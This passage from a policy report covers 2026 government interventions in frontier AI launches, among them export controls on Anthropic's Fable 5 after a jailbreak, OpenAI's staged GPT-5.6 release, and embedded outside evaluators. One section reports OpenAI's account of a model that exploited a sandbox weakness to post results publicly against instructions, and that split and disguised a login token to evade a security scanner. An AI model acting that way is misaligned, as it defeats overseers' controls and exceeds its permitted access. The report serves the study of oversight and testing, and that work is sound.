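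Pressure on the Commerce Department grew over the next two weeks. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Two days later, four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first and what it would take to lift the restrictions. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

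On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". He also exempted those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. In *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Wingrove and Metz (2026) interpreted Fable 5's continued unavailability as a sign that officials were still wary of making the underlying technology broadly available.

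Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that his team had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. Anthropic began restoring public access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

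Testing before launch did not protect Fable 5 from government intervention, partly because the testers and the Commerce Department seem to have used different standards. The testers had looked for a universal jailbreak and found none, but the department acted on a narrow one. Both findings could be correct, but nobody had agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would intervene. A developer should ask its government testers about that threshold before launch, and get the answer from an official who can speak for the wider department.

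### Anthropic's commitments on future releases

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the US government. It would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its own staff would work alongside the evaluators. It would notify officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It would also provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

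Fortune (2026) interpreted these commitments as an attempt to avoid similar delays. They may help, but the published list binds only Anthropic. It includes no government promise to raise concerns before issuing an order and no limit on how long a restriction can last. Anthropic also did not promise to wait for approval before launching.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on four factors: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

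The Amazon technique shows why the weighting matters. By Anthropic's account, it would score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same work, and low on breadth. But it could score high on ease of use, because it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and it would be easy to find once Anthropic had described it publicly. The technique might look moderately serious if developers average the four scores, but it looks trivial if low added ability overrides the rest. A shared scale will prevent disputes like the one in June only if the government also accepts how the scores are combined.

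### The legal power behind the order

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which control what American companies may send abroad. BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the Anthropic case as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

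These letters are quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments, and that the Anthropic order had no interagency review (S&P Global (2026)). A developer can therefore satisfy every agency that tested its model and still receive an order from an office that took no part in the testing.

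Lutnick cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The main legal dispute is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user sends prompts and gets answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" is a considerable stretch. Mayer Brown also points to three opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which BIS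 said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

The department's best reply is probably that access to a model transfers some of its technology, because a rival can train its own model on large numbers of the first model's answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay casts doubt on this argument because the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the rule on foreign nationals inside the country, even though engineers can sometimes recover source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favourable to the government and considered the legal authority plausible.

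The order's worldwide reach looks like its weakest point legally. The rule Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, but his order also applied to a Canadian office worker. Still, a good legal case would not have saved the launch. The government lifted the controls a week after the customer sued, long before a court was likely to rule.

### The request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6

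OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's shutdown, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. News broke the next day that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to begin the release with a small set of government-approved partners. Altman told his staff he hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks later.

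The preview began on Friday 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". But Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer. The difference matters because a company that only shares a list can keep a customer that officials object to. Altman's complaint suggests that officials did more than receive the list. He wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*). OpenAI did not name the partners, so outsiders cannot check who benefited.

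CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch, and OpenAI announced it that night. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official denied that the government had given approval, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

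Neither side has publicly cited a legal power behind the request. Officials reportedly made it because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to know that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's results partly support the comparison to Mythos. On ExploitBench, which tests attack skills, the flagship version, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview while writing about a third as much text. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs without building a complete working attack on its own.

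Executive Order 14409 lets developers work with the government to choose trusted partners, but officials had not yet finished the framework for doing so. The process OpenAI agreed to therefore had no published criteria or time limit. OpenAI agreed two weeks after its competitor had lost access to two models. It could apparently have refused, but it had good reason to worry about the consequences. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path.

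The request still did less damage than the order against Anthropic, because OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for a model they had never used, while Anthropic's customers lost a product they were already using. A developer that expects officials to object should want to hear the objections before launch, even if that makes a restricted start more likely.

### The arguments over government intervention

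Officials had a reasonable security concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying abilities, so a jailbreak that defeated all of Fable's safeguards could give anyone a tool that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government's finding of risk some factual basis. When asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call. He did not publish the evaluation.

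Anthropic objected that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could launch anything. This argument is convincing if the government applied the standard Anthropic described, since UK AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. It is less convincing if officials considered how dangerous the exposed ability was, because most models have less dangerous abilities than Fable 5. The Commerce Department has not said which standard it used. Anthropic still wanted a law that let officials block unsafe launches through a fair and transparent process.

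Altman's objection concerns competition as well as principle. Early access gives companies a commercial advantage, and whoever chooses the customers decides which companies get it. The government may well know better than a developer which power companies or hospitals are most exposed to attack. A fair compromise would let officials nominate such organisations and reject others for stated security reasons, and let the developer choose the rest.

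Other critics thought the voluntary process was too weak. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler cited the bureau's power to restrict models in response. That power makes the process less voluntary but not reliable, because it is legally contested and officials have to notice a danger before they can use it. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing open rules that apply equally to everyone.

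The R Street Institute criticised the use of export controls, arguing that they depend on physical goods that inspectors can count and track by serial number, and that software has no equivalent. The shutdown supports this point, since a rule about foreigners also took the models away from Americans. By 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were again calling for tighter rules on advanced AI, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026). They have commercial reasons to want clear rules, which is unsurprising after the events of June.

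### Who restricted GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

Two later launches also began with restrictions. Google appears to have restricted one of them, Gemini 4 Argon, by its own choice rather than at officials' request. On 30 September, it released the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to keep it from hackers. Google presented this as its own decision and said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

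Google gave no date for the public release, so it had no deadline to miss. It opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), but free users still had no access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. The restricted stage lasted 13 days, the same as GPT-5.6's, but two cases are too few to treat this as a standard length.

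It is less certain who wanted GPT-6 Astra's restrictions, which kept some cyber abilities for vetted defenders in the Daybreak programme. OpenAI's leadership made the launch decision, which suggests the company set the terms. But OpenAI gave its own safety reasons for GPT-5.6's phased release while also citing the government's request, so a company's safety reasons don't rule out a request from officials.

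| Model | Restriction | Wider access | Who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Off for all users from 12 June | From 1 July | US government, by legal order |
| Mythos 5 | Off for all users from 12 June; approved US organisations from 26 June | Still limited to selected organisations in July | US government, by legal order; Anthropic had already limited it to trusted partners |
| GPT-5.6 | Selected partners from 26 June | Public launch on 9 July | OpenAI, at the US government's request |
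| GPT-6 Astra | Some cyber abilities only for vetted defenders from 3 September | Standard version with stronger safeguards | Apparently OpenAI; no government request established |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted cybersecurity experts from 30 September | Paying customers from 13 October | Google, by its own account |

### A contingency plan

A developer should prepare for both a polite request before launch and an order that takes effect immediately. The schedule buffer covers some of the lost time, but it doesn't give engineers a way to restrict the model. Anthropic had about six and a half hours between the letter and midnight on a Friday. A useful rehearsal would start without warning on a Friday evening and measure how long on-call staff take to cut off one group of users, and then all users.

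#### Restricted-access mode

The developer needs a working version of the service that admits only approved organisations. It should be able to limit access by organisation, user and capability, so that a concern about hacking does not stop a customer from analysing contracts. Google's Fairwind programme for Argon is a reasonable example to follow. Google vets each organisation, limits access to approved teams and bars partners from reselling or sharing that access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

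The developer has to vet organisations before launch. If each check takes two hours of staff time and the team has 30 staff hours a day for vetting, it can check 15 organisations a day. At that rate, checking 200 organisations, roughly the number with access to Mythos through Glasswing in June, would take 14 working days, which is longer than Anthropic's whole suspension of 12 weekdays.

#### Verifying nationality and organisation

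A user's location does not reliably show their nationality. A location check would admit a French engineer in San Francisco and block an American in Paris. The June order also used a legal definition of "foreign person" that includes companies incorporated abroad but not lawful permanent residents of the United States. Screening users by citizenship would therefore exclude permanent residents who were allowed to use the model.

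To prepare for an order restricting access by nationality, the developer can verify organisations in advance and have each one certify which of its staff are eligible. Asking every user for identity documents would be slower and more intrusive, and the stored documents would attract thieves. The developer would have to accept that such an order may force it to shut off ordinary consumer accounts, but this plan keeps the model available to some defenders while lawyers negotiate over access for everyone else.

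Business customers can also reach a model indirectly. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for internal tools, automated agents and outside suppliers that might pass requests from foreign staff to a restricted model. The developer should give customers a report of the accounts and connections that have used the model, so they don't have to search for that information during an emergency.

The developer's own staff need the same check. For two weeks, the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, potentially including people needed to repair the safeguards. A developer should know which eligible engineers can operate the model, retrain a classifier and run tests without help from colleagues who have lost access. Employment lawyers should help collect this information, because US law limits how companies may treat workers based on citizenship. If officials lift a restriction in stages,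 the developer should first request an exemption for the repair team.

#### Rollback

The previous model is the obvious fallback. Anthropic already used Opus 4.8 to answer requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked, and customers could still use Opus 4.8 after the shutdown. But a fallback that handles 5% of requests may fail when it suddenly receives all of them. The developer should reserve enough capacity for its most important customers and test switching to the fallback under a realistic load.

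Engineers also need a complete list of the names and routes by which customers can reach the model, including cloud platforms run by other companies. Missing one could leave the model available in violation of the order. A badly planned shutdown could also stop an agent halfway through changing a customer's files. The system should refuse new tasks, bring running ones to a safe stop within the time allowed, and record when each route closed. Customers should also test the fallback in advance, because it may not meet their own validation or data-handling rules.

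#### Customer notice

The developer should have a notice ready that says which models are affected, which still work, when access ended and when the next update will come. Anthropic told customers on the day of the order that its other models were unaffected, which was probably the most useful fact for them. It also called the order a misunderstanding and played down the evidence before it had finished reviewing the Amazon report. If a developer puts its objections in a separate statement, lawyers and engineers can check the disputed claims without delaying the notice.

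A restricted preview needs a different notice, one that tells excluded customers whether they can apply, who decides, and whether a refusal came from the developer or the government. If officials have a say in who gets access, the developer should disclose this even if it can't name the partners. It should not promise a public release date until officials have stated in writing what they are waiting for.

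#### One contact for officials

Anthropic's discussions with the government involved two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies. If each agency calls a different executive, the company may make conflicting promises. One person, with a deputy, should receive every request and record who made it. That person needs enough authority to turn off a model at night but doesn't have to be the chief executive. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background, which reportedly reduced friction.

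The House members' questions to Lutnick also make a good list for the first call:

- Is this a request or a legal order, and under what authority?
- Which model, users and abilities does it cover, and do employees count?
- What evidence is it based on, and can technical staff see it?
- Do other public models have the same ability?
- Can the company repair the problem before the restriction starts?
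- What would end the restriction, and who decides?

The contact should ask for the answers in writing. If the government is making a request, the contact should also propose an end date. For example, the restriction could expire after 14 days unless officials renew it and give a reason. The same approach works for requests about testers, such as the one reported in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). If officials refuse to set a date, the company will know not to announce one. If they issue an order, the developer should comply while it applies for licences or exemptions, because a public dispute is unlikely to restore access the same day.

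The contact also needs technical evidence quickly. The safeguards team should be able to reproduce a reported jailbreak on the new model and several older ones within a day. That comparison was central to Anthropic's defence. Having it on the first weekend would have given officials something specific to discuss. Where its privacy terms allow, the team should also keep recent usage records to check whether anyone outside the company has used the same technique. Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule for Fable 5 made such a search possible, although the company acknowledged that the policy had significant downsides with customers.

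## Keeping evaluators involved before, between and after launches

A single test before launch can come too late, because the developer's own staff may already be using the model, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 illustrates. It can also end too soon, because developers keep changing models after release. UK AISI found that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview outperformed the one it had tested first.

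### Failures during internal use

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. After OpenAI gave its staff limited, monitored access, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for public submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and posted its result publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's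 Opus 4.7.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem, but a security scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misbehaviour, though OpenAI gave no catch rate. It rated every miss as low-severity, including an unsuccessful attempt to enter other employees' computing environments without good reason. An outside evaluator might have rated that attempt as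 more serious.

This is a company's account of one model, but OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own failures. It is good evidence that trouble can start before a launch, but weaker evidence that an earlier test would have prevented it, because OpenAI's own tests missed it. Outside evaluators using similar short tasks would probably have missed it too.

Evaluators need longer tests as well as earlier access. If a model works on one task for a week, a realistic test takes a week, and three rounds take three weeks. The longest documented period of government testing before a release was about eight days, so tests like these have to start well before the launch.

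### Five ways to spread the testing out

| Procedure | What the developer builds | Main cost | Effect on the pre-launch window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints during training | A secure service that runs unfinished models under fixed version names | Computing power and engineers' time | Set-up and much of the elicitation happen before it opens |
| Tests before internal deployment | A block on staff access until someone approves the results; long-task tests; a monitor | Staff wait for the new model | Long agent tasks finish early, though further training may make the results out of date |
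| Embedded evaluators | Workspace, accounts, and rules on what staff may tell the evaluators | Staff time and wider exposure of secrets | Evaluators spend less time learning how the model and its tests work |
| Standing access after launch | Permanent test accounts, and servers for old versions | Running old models; the risk that someone steals a test account | Some slow tests can finish after launch, if the developer can still withdraw the model |
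| Retests of updated models | An automated comparison suite and a log of changes | Testing time for every update | Evaluators start the next launch with recent scores to compare |

Access to earlier checkpoints could shorten the launch schedule substantially. Suppose evaluators would spend 10 days of a 30-day window adapting prompts and tools, and earlier checkpoints let them do 8 days of that work in advance. The window falls to 22 days, and the 44-day launch schedule worked out earlier falls to 36. However, if fixes and a retest still take 12 days, the evaluators have to report serious faults by day 10 instead of day 18. The shorter window is safe only if they have also used the earlier access to look for faults.

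### Checkpoints and safety cases during training

Evaluators can run the same short tests on each checkpoint and begin harder ones when the scores jump. OpenAI has supported outside tests on early checkpoints since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

A developer also has to decide whether training should continue. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI called them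 an "aspirational north star" for AI because new abilities are hard to predict.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines advise developers to avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. A live monitor should alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, so a safety case for training would not have settled whether OpenAI's staff should use the model that escaped its sandbox.

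Evaluators could save time by checking a safety case instead of working out what needs testing. But the developer writes the case, so evaluators also have to be free to test for risks it leaves out.

OpenAI later proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play. OpenAI suggested basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, so a government would find it hard to enforce a threshold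 based on them.

### A safety check before staff use the model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before release. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and believes developers should train frontier models without live internet access. The company acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

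These are the company's own reviews. NIST describes CAISI's agreements as giving access before models are "publicly available", but that access may come long after staff start using them. A developer that wants a government to test a model before internal deployment will probably have to offer that earlier access itself.

The developer could treat the first internal use as a small launch. Evaluators would give the model long tasks in a sealed environment and check whether the monitor catches misbehaviour. The developer would then give a few employees access, review what the model does, and widen access gradually. In March, METR (2026) reported that its testers had attacked Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which have since been fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. The exercise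 suggests that outsiders can usefully test internal protections without waiting for a launch.

### Embedded evaluators

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. As a first step, it proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and assess training processes as well as finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Anthropic had committed to this on its own and that Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same.

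Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture. On 15 October, it announced employee-level access for six METR researchers, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Arrangement | Subject | Team and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; ongoing | Company laptops, office space, and tools like those of Anthropic's risk teams | No company veto; redactions only in narrow categories |
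| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential details |
| OpenAI with METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | Samples of checkpoints, test records and monitoring records | – |
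| OpenAI with Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, tests, safety-case documents and approved staff | No results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI with Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | – | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

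In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the OpenAI projects but concluded that they do not meet Altman's pledge. The assessors can't read Slack, they can speak only to certain staff, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. That seems right, and Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to what both companies promised. OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

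All these evaluators are private, so a government that wants to test against classified knowledge still needs its own access. The embedded team could shorten the government's testing by passing its test tools and earlier results to CAISI or UK AISI, if the access agreements allow it.

### Testing after release

CAISI's agreements also cover assessment after deployment, and the two stages can support each other. In its work on ChatGPT Agent, CAISI used early access from OpenAI to learn how the product was built before attacking the released version.

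Evaluators also need to keep their access to a model version after the developer replaces it. Charnock and colleagues point out that this lets outsiders repeat earlier tests and keeps the developer from publishing only its best runs.

Regular retests could take a lot of evaluators' time. Suppose a developer updates its model every two weeks and each update needs a one-day comparison. If five of those updates a year each also trigger a five-day retest under the agreed list of changes, the developer's models need 51 days of testing a year. Five such developers would need 255 days, about a full working year for one team. Automation could do much of the comparison work, but evaluators would still have to investigate surprising scores.

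### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
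2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Unlike a test tied to a launch date, the accord covers both training and deployment, but an audit of controls need not measure what a model can do. The accord names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and signatories will meet to agree on standards. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws".

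ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord. Some signatories also plan their own common standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to form a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi).

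### Objections to closer involvement

Developers worry most about leaks. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Developers can reduce the risk by showing each person only what their job requires. Evaluators can also restrict information internally. METR (2026), for example, sorts what it receives into six levels of confidentiality.

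The two companies also have different rules for conversations with staff. Anthropic's employees may speak to METR as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. OpenAI gives Apollo a list of approved employees, and if anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI's rule protects secrets better, but an employee with a serious concern may not want the company to know who raised it.

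In October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to the CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, a developer with embedded evaluators needs a written rule on what staff may share without asking first.

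Working closely with developers can also make evaluators less independent. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work and already ran a joint business group with the firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the research teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism.

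The best reply is that evaluators with inside access have criticised their hosts. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR considered little evidence about the overall level of risk. This is one case, from before METR's researchers had offices at Anthropic, but it shows why the right to publish matters more than physical distance. Apollo has a weaker right to publish. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

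Evaluators are also short-staffed. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his claim. Three researchers had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missing key details. Six people working for four months can do far more, especially on a narrow subject such as Apollo's, but they can't check everything the company does, so their reports should list what they didn't examine. The developer's staff also have to answer their questions, and a single liaison can prevent several teams from asking the same engineers for the same records.

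The hardest problem is that none of these arrangements clearly gives an outside evaluator the power to stop a training run or a launch. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners have a regulator's legal powers behind them. Amodei argues that laws take time, so companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime and let embedded evaluators verify compliance. A developer can make this more credible by naming an executive who can pause a run and must answer a serious warning within a day. If the answer is inadequate, the evaluators should be able to go directly to the board committee that the accord requires. Because the company could end a voluntary arrangement, the contract should let evaluators announce that they have lost access.
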